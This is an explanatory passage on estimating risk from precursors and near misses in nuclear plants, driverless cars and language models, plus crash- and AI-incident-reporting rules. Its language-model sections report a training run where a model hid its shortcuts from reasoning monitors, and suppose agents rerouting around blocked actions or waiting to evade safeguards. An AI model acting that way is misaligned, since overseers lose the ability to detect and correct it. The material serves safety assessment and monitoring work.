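A developer can instead try to alter the model itself. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It remained less capable than o3, a model available only through OpenAI's own services. This test is more relevant than the unaltered model's record, but it shows only what one team could achieve with the methods of the time. The weights will still be in circulation when better methods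 arrive, and those methods may make the model more capable.

Developers can also publish models in stages, from least to most capable. In 2019, OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in four sizes, starting in February with 124 million parameters and ending in November with 1.5 billion. The intervals gave researchers time to look for misuse of the smaller versions. Each release was still permanent, and the larger models could have had dangerous abilities that the smaller ones lacked. But a developer that finds a serious problem with one version can decide not to publish the next.

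## Learning from precursors and near misses

An assessor who sees almost no serious failures can still learn from events that came close to one. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, describe two ways organisations do this. One is to study everything that happened in each event, not just the outcome. The other is to consider what nearly happened, treating the actual outcome as one of several that were possible. For example, an airline that has never had a collision may have had many flights that passed too close to another aircraft.

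A precursor can warn of a specific accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted.

### How the nuclear programme scores an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A review group had recommended the year before that it make more use of operating experience. The programme estimates how close each event came to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to melt. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the process, which has four main steps:

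1. Screen the event reports that plants must file by law, keeping those that involve problems such as a loss of outside power or a failure of safety equipment. About 85% drop out here.
2. Have an analyst review the rest and discard any that a simple calculation shows to be minor.
3. Map each remaining event onto a risk model of that particular plant. The model contains event trees, diagrams that start from a disturbance and branch at each safeguard according to whether it works.
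4. Mark everything that failed in the real event as failed, and recalculate the probability of core damage.

The fourth step assigns the usual probability of failure to equipment that worked during the event or wasn't needed, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program Summary Description* (2008). The result is the probability that the same situation would have ended in core damage, given that everything that went right could have gone wrong.

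If a plant discovers broken equipment before any disturbance occurs, analysts calculate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted. The calculation can reveal a risk nobody noticed at the time. Suppose a generator fails its monthly test and turns out to have been broken since the previous one. If the plant had also taken its other generator out of service for five days that month, it had no working generator during that time. Analysts search other reports from the same plant for overlaps like this.

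The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts an event as a precursor if its probability of leading to core damage was at least one in a million (10^-6). At 10^-4 it is an "important" precursor, and at 10^-3 a "significant" one, which the NRC reports to Congress. The threshold can be higher for disturbances, because the NRC wants to exclude routine shutdowns. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caused an automatic shutdown with a core damage probability of 6 in a million. It did not count as a precursor because the threshold for Waterford was 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at South Texas that July did count, although its probability was only 4 in a million. The number of precursors therefore depends partly on the thresholds the NRC sets.

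### Davis-Besse and the recent record

The latest event on the NRC's list of significant precursors occurred at Davis-Besse in 2002, with a core damage probability of 6 in 1,000. The plant had cracked nozzles and damage to the head of its reactor vessel, which could have let cooling water escape. Debris might also have clogged the sump that supplies water for emergency cooling, and the high-pressure pumps might have failed while recirculating that water. The combination was dangerous because a leak through the damaged head would have made the plant depend on that equipment.

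Davis-Besse appears on the list seven times. The two events with the highest probabilities are a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama (0.4), which started when an engineer used a candle to check for air leaks, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California (0.3).

Recent precursors have been much milder. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes 165 event reports, of which 24 needed further analysis. Nine of these were precursors, and an inspection found one more. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 are the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Only two of them were "important", compared with about five a year in the decade before NRC (1998) reviewed the trend. NRC (2026) reported no abnormal occurrences at commercial reactors in fiscal 2025, a category that includes any significant precursor.

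Failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, equalling the programme's record. The overall count does not show this worsening. A count of accidents could not have given this early warning, because there were no accidents.

### A small event tree

The following numbers are invented. A plant loses outside power once every 20 years on average. Its emergency generators then fail to start one time in 100, and if they fail, a backup pump fails one time in 20. The core melts only if both fail, so the probability of core damage after a loss of power is

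1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000

and the accident rate is one per 40,000 years of operation.

Now suppose that a group of such plants has run for a total of 1,000 years, with 50 losses of power and no core damage. In 49 cases the generators started, and each of these events scores 1 in 2,000. In the other case the generators failed and the pump worked, which scores 1 in 20. To estimate the accident rate, the assessor adds up the scores and divides by the years of operation:

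(49 × 1/2,000 + 1 × 1/20) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0745 / 1,000

This is about one accident per 13,000 years. The rule of three, which uses only the absence of accidents, cannot rule out any rate below one per 333 years. The precursor estimate is 40 times lower than that limit because it also uses data from regular tests of the plants' generators and pumps, which fail often enough for engineers to measure their reliability. The estimate depends on the event tree to combine those measurements correctly.

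### Why the sum counts some accidents more than once

The estimate in the example is three times too high. The one generator failure was slightly unlucky, since 50 losses of power would produce only half a failure on average, but there is also an error that more data would not remove. Over 10,000 losses of power, the expected results are:

| After the loss of power | Events | Score of each | Total |
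|---|---|---|---|
| Generators start | 9,900 | 1 in 2,000 | 4.95 |
| Generators fail, pump works | 95 | 1 in 20 | 4.75 |
| Both fail, core damage | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The true number of accidents is 5, but the scores add up to 14.7. Each row on its own is a reasonable estimate of the number of accidents, so adding the rows counts the same risk three times. Each further safeguard in the sequence would add about five to the total. The assessor can avoid this by counting at only one point in the tree. For example, counting all 100 generator failures at 1 in 20 each, whatever the pump did afterwards, gives exactly 5.

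Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, show that summing the conditional probabilities overestimates the accident rate, and propose a Bayesian method that uses successes as well as failures. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, raise a related objection to the NRC giving Three Mile Island a conditional probability of 1 because the core melted. They argue that the valve that stuck open could have closed, so the same circumstances would not always have led to core damage.

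The programme's early estimates were controversial. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that analysts found 169 precursors in about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 years of reactor operation. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate was 14 times lower. In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) examined the 1969–1979 study, to which their own company had contributed much of the work. They found the scores reasonable for ranking events, but warned against treating the rate obtained by summing them as an absolute estimate or using it to predict the future. Plants repair the faults that precursors reveal, so the old failure probabilities may no longer apply.

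Wheatley and colleagues are more optimistic about the sum. In their own analysis, the American core damage rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to below one per 10,000 reactor-years. They also calculate a worldwide rate directly from accidents. Five damaged cores in 15,000 reactor-years give a rate of about 3 per 10,000, with a 95% interval from 1 to 10. That average includes decades of older practice, so it is a poor guide to present risk.

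Sattison considers it inappropriate to infer overall trends from the programme's reports, because the selection rules and risk models changed so often. A large improvement is still likely, since double counting would have inflated both the earlier and the later figures. But its exact size is uncertain, and any estimate depends heavily on a few events. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the decade's total risk, so a different judgement about either would noticeably change the result.

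### Accident paths that the tree leaves out

Double counting makes the estimate too high, but the estimate is too low when the model leaves out paths to an accident. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the NRC's models missed 30% of the American precursors from 2000 to 2010. The risk model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 309 event trees and more than 21,000 basic events, and nobody can prove that even a model this large is complete.

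Analysts sometimes cannot score an event that may matter. The report on 1990 identified 28 precursors, and another 53 events that were potentially significant but were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information. Leaving those 53 out of the sum amounts to scoring them zero. Sattison concludes, more usefully, that an event that does not fit the model may be a sign that the model is inadequate.

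Safeguards can also fail together. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck two neighbouring Japanese nuclear plants. Three cores melted at Fukushima Daiichi. At Fukushima Daini, one of the four outside power lines survived, and the operators prevented core damage. An assessor who had treated the four lines as independent would have considered the loss of three almost impossible.

### Near misses on the road

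Driverless cars produce far more near misses than nuclear plants do, and engineers can measure many of them automatically. One measure is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and approaching it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. For vehicles whose paths cross, researchers often use post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

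Hard braking is easier to record but more difficult to interpret. It may mean the car noticed a hazard too late, or that it reacted well when someone else made a mistake. Some dangerous errors involve neither hard braking nor a short time to collision. A car that drives smoothly into an empty construction zone may show nothing unusual on either measure, so Waymo's 24 entries into closed freeway lanes needed their own category.

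Engineers can use extreme value theory, the same statistics that Jones and colleagues applied to prompts, to forecast crashes from near misses. A crash is a time margin of zero, so they fit a curve to the smallest margins they observe and extend it to zero. Suppose that at one intersection, 10,000 pairs of vehicles a year come within 2 seconds of each other, 1,000 within 1.5 seconds and 100 within 1 second. If the number keeps falling tenfold with each half second, there will be 10 encounters within half a second and one crash a year. If the number instead fell eightfold with each half second from the same 10,000, the forecast would be 2.4 crashes a year.

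In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) applied the theory to right-angle collisions at signalised intersections, using post-encroachment times from video. The method does not need crash records, so the researchers could use those records to check its forecasts. They found a promising relationship between the forecasts and recorded crashes, but short observation periods leave a lot of uncertainty about the tail of the distribution.

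The forecast also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses. This is plausible if both result from drivers misjudging a gap, but less so if most near misses involve drivers who see each other and brake late, while most crashes involve a driver who never looked. A driverless car whose software doesn't detect a pedestrian may crash without any pattern of increasingly narrow escapes beforehand.

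### Why disengagement counts mislead

A disengagement occurs when a test car's software hands back control or the safety driver takes over. California has collected disengagement counts from companies testing cars in the state, and commentators have often ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

The ranking depends heavily on what each company tells its drivers. Suppose two companies have equally good software that would crash once in 100,000 miles if no driver intervened. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and records 100 disengagements over that distance. The other tells them to wait until a crash seems likely, and records two. The second company looks 50 times better, although its tests are more dangerous. Publishing the ranking also gives companies a reason to discourage their drivers from taking over or to test on easier roads.

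The measure stops working when there is no safety driver. Waymo's driverless miles contain no disengagements of this kind, because nobody was in the driver's seat to take control.

A developer can learn more from disengagements by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. Many would have ended safely, and the developer can sort the rest by how serious the crash would have been. This is similar to the NRC's scoring because it treats the driver's successful intervention as a safeguard that could have failed. However, an inaccurate simulator would make the results unreliable.

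### Checking a warning sign against crashes

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the number of failures does. To test whether hard braking is a good one, a developer should define it precisely, record it for several cities or software versions, and check whether those with more hard braking later have more crashes. The developer should make its predictions before looking at the crash data, just as OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the results. Otherwise it could try dozens of definitions and keep the one that happened to fit the crash data.

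At its current injury-crash rate, Waymo would have to drive about 150 million miles to record 100 injury crashes, and it may change its software many times before then. Even an indicator that has predicted injuries well may fail to predict deaths.

A developer should also repeat the check after using the indicator to improve the car. If engineers train a car to avoid hard braking, it may brake hard less often because it keeps a safer distance, or because it brakes too gently in an emergency. The indicator would improve in both cases, but crashes would become less frequent in the first and more frequent in the second.

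Some precursors are worth acting on before anyone has validated them statistically. For example, Waymo could tell that driving among construction workers in closed lanes was dangerous without first showing that closed-lane entries correlate with injuries. Validation matters more when a developer wants to use a low count of a precursor as evidence of safety.

### Precursors in the use of language models

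A language model produces several kinds of precursor. A filter may block a harmful answer before the user sees it. A person may refuse to approve a dangerous action that an agent has proposed. An agent may also attempt something harmful and fail only by luck, for instance because a password had expired.

Applying the nuclear method here would mean taking the model's error as given and estimating how often the remaining safeguard would have failed. If that safeguard is human approval, a developer could measure its failure rate by planting dangerous commands among the real ones. Suppose reviewers stop 180 of 200 planted commands, or 90%. If they stop 27 dangerous commands in real use, agents probably proposed about 30, and about three got through. This estimate is useful even if nobody has reported any damage, and it gives the developer a reason to look for the commands that got through.

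Lucky failures can prompt a similar search. Suppose half of a company's customers give their agents permission to delete databases, and the company finds in its records four attempted deletions that failed because the agent lacked permission. If agents behave the same way for both groups, there have probably been about four successful deletions among the customers who gave permission.

A safeguard that stops working is a precursor even if nothing bad happens. Suppose a software error switches off an output filter for six hours, during which people have 2 million conversations. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations and the filter normally misses one in 50, the expected number of harmful answers that reach users rises from 0.4 to 20. The developer can calculate this without waiting for complaints.

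### Do the remaining safeguards fail independently?

All these calculations need the safeguard's failure rate on the cases that actually reach it, which may be very different from its average rate in tests. Suppose a model produces 1,010 harmful answers in plain language, and its filter misses 1% of them. It produces another 100 in a coded form that users have invented, and the filter misses 90% of those:

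| Harmful answers | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,010 in plain language | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 in coded form | 10 | 90 |

The developer sees 1,010 blocked answers. If it applies the 1% miss rate to all of them, it will estimate that about ten others got through, but the real number is 100. Precursors are most common where the safeguard works well, so the log contains the least information about the most dangerous cases.

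A second safeguard may share this weakness. If the filter and a later monitor are both language models trained on similar data, they may both fail to understand the code. Multiplying their miss rates would then make the risk look much smaller than it is. Human reviewers can also share a weakness with the model. An agent that misunderstands a task may give reviewers a convincing explanation for a harmful command, because the explanation follows logically from its mistake.

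A developer can test whether safeguards fail on the same cases by passing the cases that one safeguard missed to the next, instead of testing each on a separate sample. It can also use different kinds of safeguards. A hard limit on payments, for example, is unlikely to fail for the same reason as a filter that reads text.

### Can anyone draw the event tree?

A reactor event tree works because the harm is clearly defined, physics limits the ways of reaching it, and engineers know which safeguard comes next. A few uses of language models have a similar structure. For example, an agent can make an unauthorised payment only if it proposes the payment, gets past an approval step, and uses an account with enough money. An assessor can draw that tree and measure how often each branch is taken.

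Most serious harms from a frontier model are harder to represent in an event tree. A chatbot may make a user more and more dependent over several months without any single step that a safeguard could stop. Unlike a reactor component, a capable agent may also respond to a blocked action by finding another route. A blocked attempt may then make a second one more likely, in which case the branches can't be treated as independent. A model that deliberately waits for an opportunity might leave no failed attempts to observe. New releases can also add branches and change the probabilities on existing ones.

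A precursor programme is still valuable for finding paths to these harms and deciding what to fix first. Basin and colleagues thought that the early nuclear scores were better for ranking events than for estimating an absolute rate, and this is even more true of scores for language models. A developer can investigate an attempted security breach without scoring it, but it should not add up the scores of the events it understands and present the total as the probability of catastrophe.

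### When training hides the warning sign

A model's written reasoning can contain precursors, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Penalising the model whenever it writes such a plan trains it to stop writing about cheating, but not necessarily to stop cheating.

Google's October 2026 report, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describes an accidental experiment of this kind. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning by mistake. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while becoming much less able to detect the shortcuts that remained.

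Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Disengagement counts have the same problem, because pressure to reduce them can change when drivers take over without improving the software. In a nuclear plant, engineers can respond to a precursor by repairing the valve, and the next test will show whether the repair worked. Training is a less precise repair, because it can also change how the model's faults show up.

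A developer can detect this by measuring the same behaviour in two ways. For a coding task, it can look for shortcuts in both the model's reasoning and the finished code. If shortcuts become rarer in the reasoning but not in the code, the warning sign has stopped working. Keeping at least one of the measures out of training also helps, because training then doesn't directly reward the model for changing it. Neither precaution helps much with harmful plans that leave no visible trace in the model's actions.

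### Near misses mistaken for successes

People often draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version of the story. Participants gave similar ratings for the success and the near miss, and significantly different ones for the failure, although only chance had separated the near miss from the failure.

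In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Giving decision makers a calculated risk may therefore not be enough, because they can accept the estimate and still act on how safe they feel.

Feeling somewhat safer is sometimes rational. In the invented nuclear example, the pump worked when the generators failed, which is some evidence that the pump is reliable, but also that the generators are not. March and colleagues noticed this ambiguity in aviation, where every avoided collision is evidence both that the danger is real and that the pilots can handle it. Which lesson people take may depend on how someone describes the event. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012)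 found that people underestimate the danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 24 times without hurting anyone, but this is weak evidence that such mistakes are harmless. If the entries were independent, the record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an injury risk above about 12% per entry. Several cars entered the same closure, so the evidence is weaker still. An injury in one of every ten entries would be consistent with the record, and few people would call a car safe if they knew it was taking that risk.

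## Reporting and investigating failures in the field

A failure in the field can help prevent later ones only if people notice it, report it, find the cause and correct the fault. They also have to check that other operators with the same fault have corrected it too.

Aleksandar Bauranov recounts in Issues in Science and Technology that after Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, agencies spent two years searching the Atlantic for the fuselage, at an estimated cost of $40 million. They found that ice had made the speed sensors malfunction, the autopilot had disengaged, and the pilots had then mistakenly held the plane in a stall. Airbus replaced the speed probes on all its A330 and A340 aircraft, and other manufacturers tested their own sensors in icy conditions. Aviation agencies also required airline pilots around the world to have high-altitude stall training. Bauranov argues that the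 United States has nothing comparable for driverless cars, where regulators treat each company's failures as that company's problem.

### Why a count of reports is not a failure rate

Ranking companies by crash counts alone can put them in the wrong order. Suppose one company reports 100 crashes and another reports 20, but the first company's cars drove 50 million miles and the second's drove only 2 million. The first company then had 2 crashes per million miles, and the second had 10.

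The main American database of driverless-car crashes is not enough on its own to calculate crash rates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to submit how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Outsiders can calculate Waymo's crash rate because Waymo chooses to publish its mileage.

*Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (SFCTA, 2025), from San Francisco's county transport authority, cites 681 reported collisions involving autonomous vehicles in the city between July 2021 and May 2025. Monthly passenger trips rose from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024, a 112-fold increase. Even if monthly collisions had risen 50-fold over the same months, collisions per trip would have fallen by more than half.

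Missing reports also distort comparisons. Driverless cars usually record a crash in detail and send the data to the operator. But many cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may never hear about a crash unless the owner complains. Suppose two driver-assistance systems are each in use during 100 crashes over the same number of miles. One manufacturer receives data automatically and reports 95, while the other relies on complaints and reports 20. The second system looks almost five times safer, although the two are equally safe.

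Duplicate reports, by contrast, inflate the crash count. A company may update its first report, and a second company may report the same crash if it has different information. NHTSA gives these reports a shared identifier, but the matching can fail if a detail such as the vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that 9% of driver-assistance crash reports will need an update, so counting every report as a separate crash will overstate the total by about that much.

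### The American crash-reporting order

NHTSA first issued Standing General Order 2021-01 in June 2021. The version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies to companies that NHTSA names individually, currently 106 of them. They have to report certain crashes on public roads if the automation was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The deadlines depend on the type of system and the severity of the crash:

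| Result of the crash | Driverless system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month, if no other vehicle was involved or the car struck something | No report |

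The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, even if it has not verified the facts. Early reports may therefore be incomplete, but NHTSA learns of a serious crash while the evidence is fresh. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

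NHTSA publishes the reports every month after removing personal information, the exact date and part of the vehicle's identification number. Companies can ask it to withhold three fields as confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. According to Bauranov, Tesla's crash summaries in the database are redacted. When a summary is redacted, an outsider can learn that a car hit a cyclist, but not what the software did before or afterwards.

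The 2025 amendment abolished a one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes and introduced the $1,000 threshold. The amendment reduced reporting, so a drop in reports after June 2025 does not show that the cars became safer. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the decision to stop collecting reports of driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed.

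NHTSA asked for comments on the order in 2026 and announced in May that it would leave the order unchanged for now. It refused requests to collect mileage and near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also rejected independent verification of reports because it said verifying them would delay important information. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. This is a reasonable defence for a regulator looking for cases to investigate, but without mileage the public cannot turn the crash counts into rates. The current order lasts for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

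### California's additional rules

California collects some of the missing information through two agencies. The DMV permits the vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission permits passenger services.

When SFCTA reviewed the rules in September 2025, the DMV required companies testing cars to report collisions, disengagements and miles driven, but required no data from cars in commercial deployment. Reported test miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, while driverless taxi trips in San Francisco were growing rapidly. SFCTA thinks test miles probably fell because Waymo was moving from testing to deployment, which took the fastest-growing part of the industry's driving out of the DMV's figures.

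Since January 2025, the Public Utilities Commission has required passenger services to report mileage, collisions, complaints, traffic citations and cars that stop and block the road. Companies asked for confidentiality, and the first reports were heavily redacted. The commission's website still listed some earlier confidentiality claims as "under review" after more than three years.

The DMV adopted new rules in April 2026. The 2025 draft added reports of system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. Since July 2026, a separate state law, Assembly Bill 1777, has let police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices can record dangerous driving that did not end in a crash, which the federal order does not cover.

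### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over. Its software did not detect that she was trapped underneath, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet.

Cruise submitted a crash report that left out the dragging. The DMV said Cruise had also shown it a video that ended at the car's first stop, and that the DMV had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that staff had intended to rely on the video to show the dragging, but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings. More than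 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, and those in the meetings did not point it out.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. Its chief executive resigned. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

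The report left out the dragging, so it described only a car that could not avoid a person thrown in front of it. The full account also shows a software fault that could injure someone again. An assessor counting injury crashes would count one from either account, but an assessor counting software failures might count none from the report that omitted the dragging. The dragging belongs in the written narrative, which is one of the three fields that companies can ask NHTSA to withhold.

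The fault was also too rare for Cruise to rely on finding it by driving. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was only 5% to 39%. A complete report of a failure this rare may be the only field evidence available for years.

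### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights while children get on or off. NHTSA began investigating Waymo's behaviour around school buses in October 2025, after a media report about a Waymo passing a bus in Atlanta, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its cars in December, after Texas officials said the cars had illegally passed buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. In one case in Austin, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

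None of these cars hit anyone, so the federal order did not require Waymo to report the incidents. Journalists and school districts revealed them. A driverless car's operator usually has the best data about a crash, but it may not notice a violation that its software failed to recognise.

Waymo finished updating its software by mid-November 2025. It maintained that the updates had "meaningfully improved" its cars' behaviour around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). But Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses* reports that the Austin school district saw the cars illegally passing school buses again within days of the update.

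Investigating a failure can reveal causes that a count of failures would miss. According to the NTSB, on January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Because the human safeguard failed, a software update that only improved the car's detection of buses might not prevent a repeat. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so a fair comparison with human drivers would have to count their violations too.

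Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another case on March 25, which the NTSB added to its investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo will probably have changed its software many times by then, so the findings may be most useful for improving the company's procedures, such as how it trains and checks its remote assistants.

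Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on November 9, 2026 into whether the update worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo says it has not received a citation involving a school bus since March. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a car gets a citation only if a camera or a person catches it, and few school buses run during the summer holidays. To estimate the violation rate, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the updated cars have met and how many they passed illegally.

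### Orders that apply to a whole industry

Bauranov sees a wider pattern of repeated failures. Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo hit a metal barrier while turning and tried to pull over. The barrier had hooked onto the car, and the car pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles before stopping. As in the Cruise crash, the car moved after an impact when it should have stayed where it was.

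To prevent such repeats, Bauranov proposes four changes:

- a shared system for classifying incidents, so that regulators can recognise the same failure at different companies
- a power for NHTSA to order every operator to test for a dangerous behaviour, correct it and demonstrate the result by a deadline
- wider reporting, to include events such as emergency braking, sensor faults and takeovers by remote staff
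- independent public analysis of the most significant incidents

The second proposal copies the airworthiness directives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which define an unsafe condition and leave each airline to show that it has dealt with the problem. This approach suits software because companies with different programs can run the same test. After the Cruise crash, for example, NHTSA could have required every company to show that its cars do not move when someone may be trapped underneath.

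NHTSA has moved part of the way towards common requirements. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency aims to define "behavioral competencies" for all driverless cars, and tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Morrison had also called on the whole industry to fix problems that make its cars interfere with emergency services, though this was a request rather than an order with a deadline. A planned regulation listed by the White House budget office, OMB, would also identify measurements "to predict and to track safety outcomes".

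Bauranov reports that Waymo's chief executive has expressed support for government regulation, while Tesla resists standardised reporting and outside oversight. In the 2026 consultation, the main American carmakers' association asked for five business days instead of five calendar days to report serious crashes, and NHTSA refused.

NHTSA's objection to collecting near misses is strongest for very common events such as hard braking, which could produce far more reports than its staff could read. Bauranov notes that the agency lost a quarter of its staff in 2025. The objection is weaker for a short list of serious violations, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed road, which are rare enough to report individually. Some are also dangerous enough to investigate without scoring them first.

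An industry-wide order would also do little about failures that one company repeats. Waymo provides more than 95% of American robotaxi rides, by Bauranov's figures, and its school-bus violations continued after its recall. For now, the most useful power may be to make a company prove that its repair worked before it resumes normal service. Industry-wide orders will become more valuable as other companies expand.

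### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation also has a system for reporting events that did not end in an accident. Since the mid-1970s, pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff have been able to report mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system is run by NASA rather than the FAA, which regulates aviation. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

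Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries. They say that the aviation reporting system has received more than 2 million reports and revealed hazards that other sources missed. They attribute its success partly to its protections for reporters and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

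The American railway regulator copied the system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some left because they thought it was ineffective. So a promise of confidentiality is not enough if companies see no benefit in taking part.

Confidential reports help find hazards, but counting them is as misleading as counting disengagements. An airline that encourages reporting can look more dangerous than one whose staff are afraid to report problems.

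Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have practically no unions. General-purpose models can also cause harm in medicine, finance, education and many other fields, so the people who notice the harm may have no connection with the developer.

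Reporting systems meant for learning from failures usually need different rules from those meant for punishing them. An engineer is less likely to admit a mistake if the report could lead to a fine, but a company may hide a serious failure if no law requires it to report. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends requiring AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting anyone report milder ones voluntarily.

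There is some evidence that compulsory reporting changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study of American state data breach laws, which found that requiring companies to notify the state's attorney general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

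### Legal duties for frontier models

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to report certain incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws' definitions.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

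- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition, but its duties do not begin until January 2027. An earlier version would have applied only to incidents linked to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

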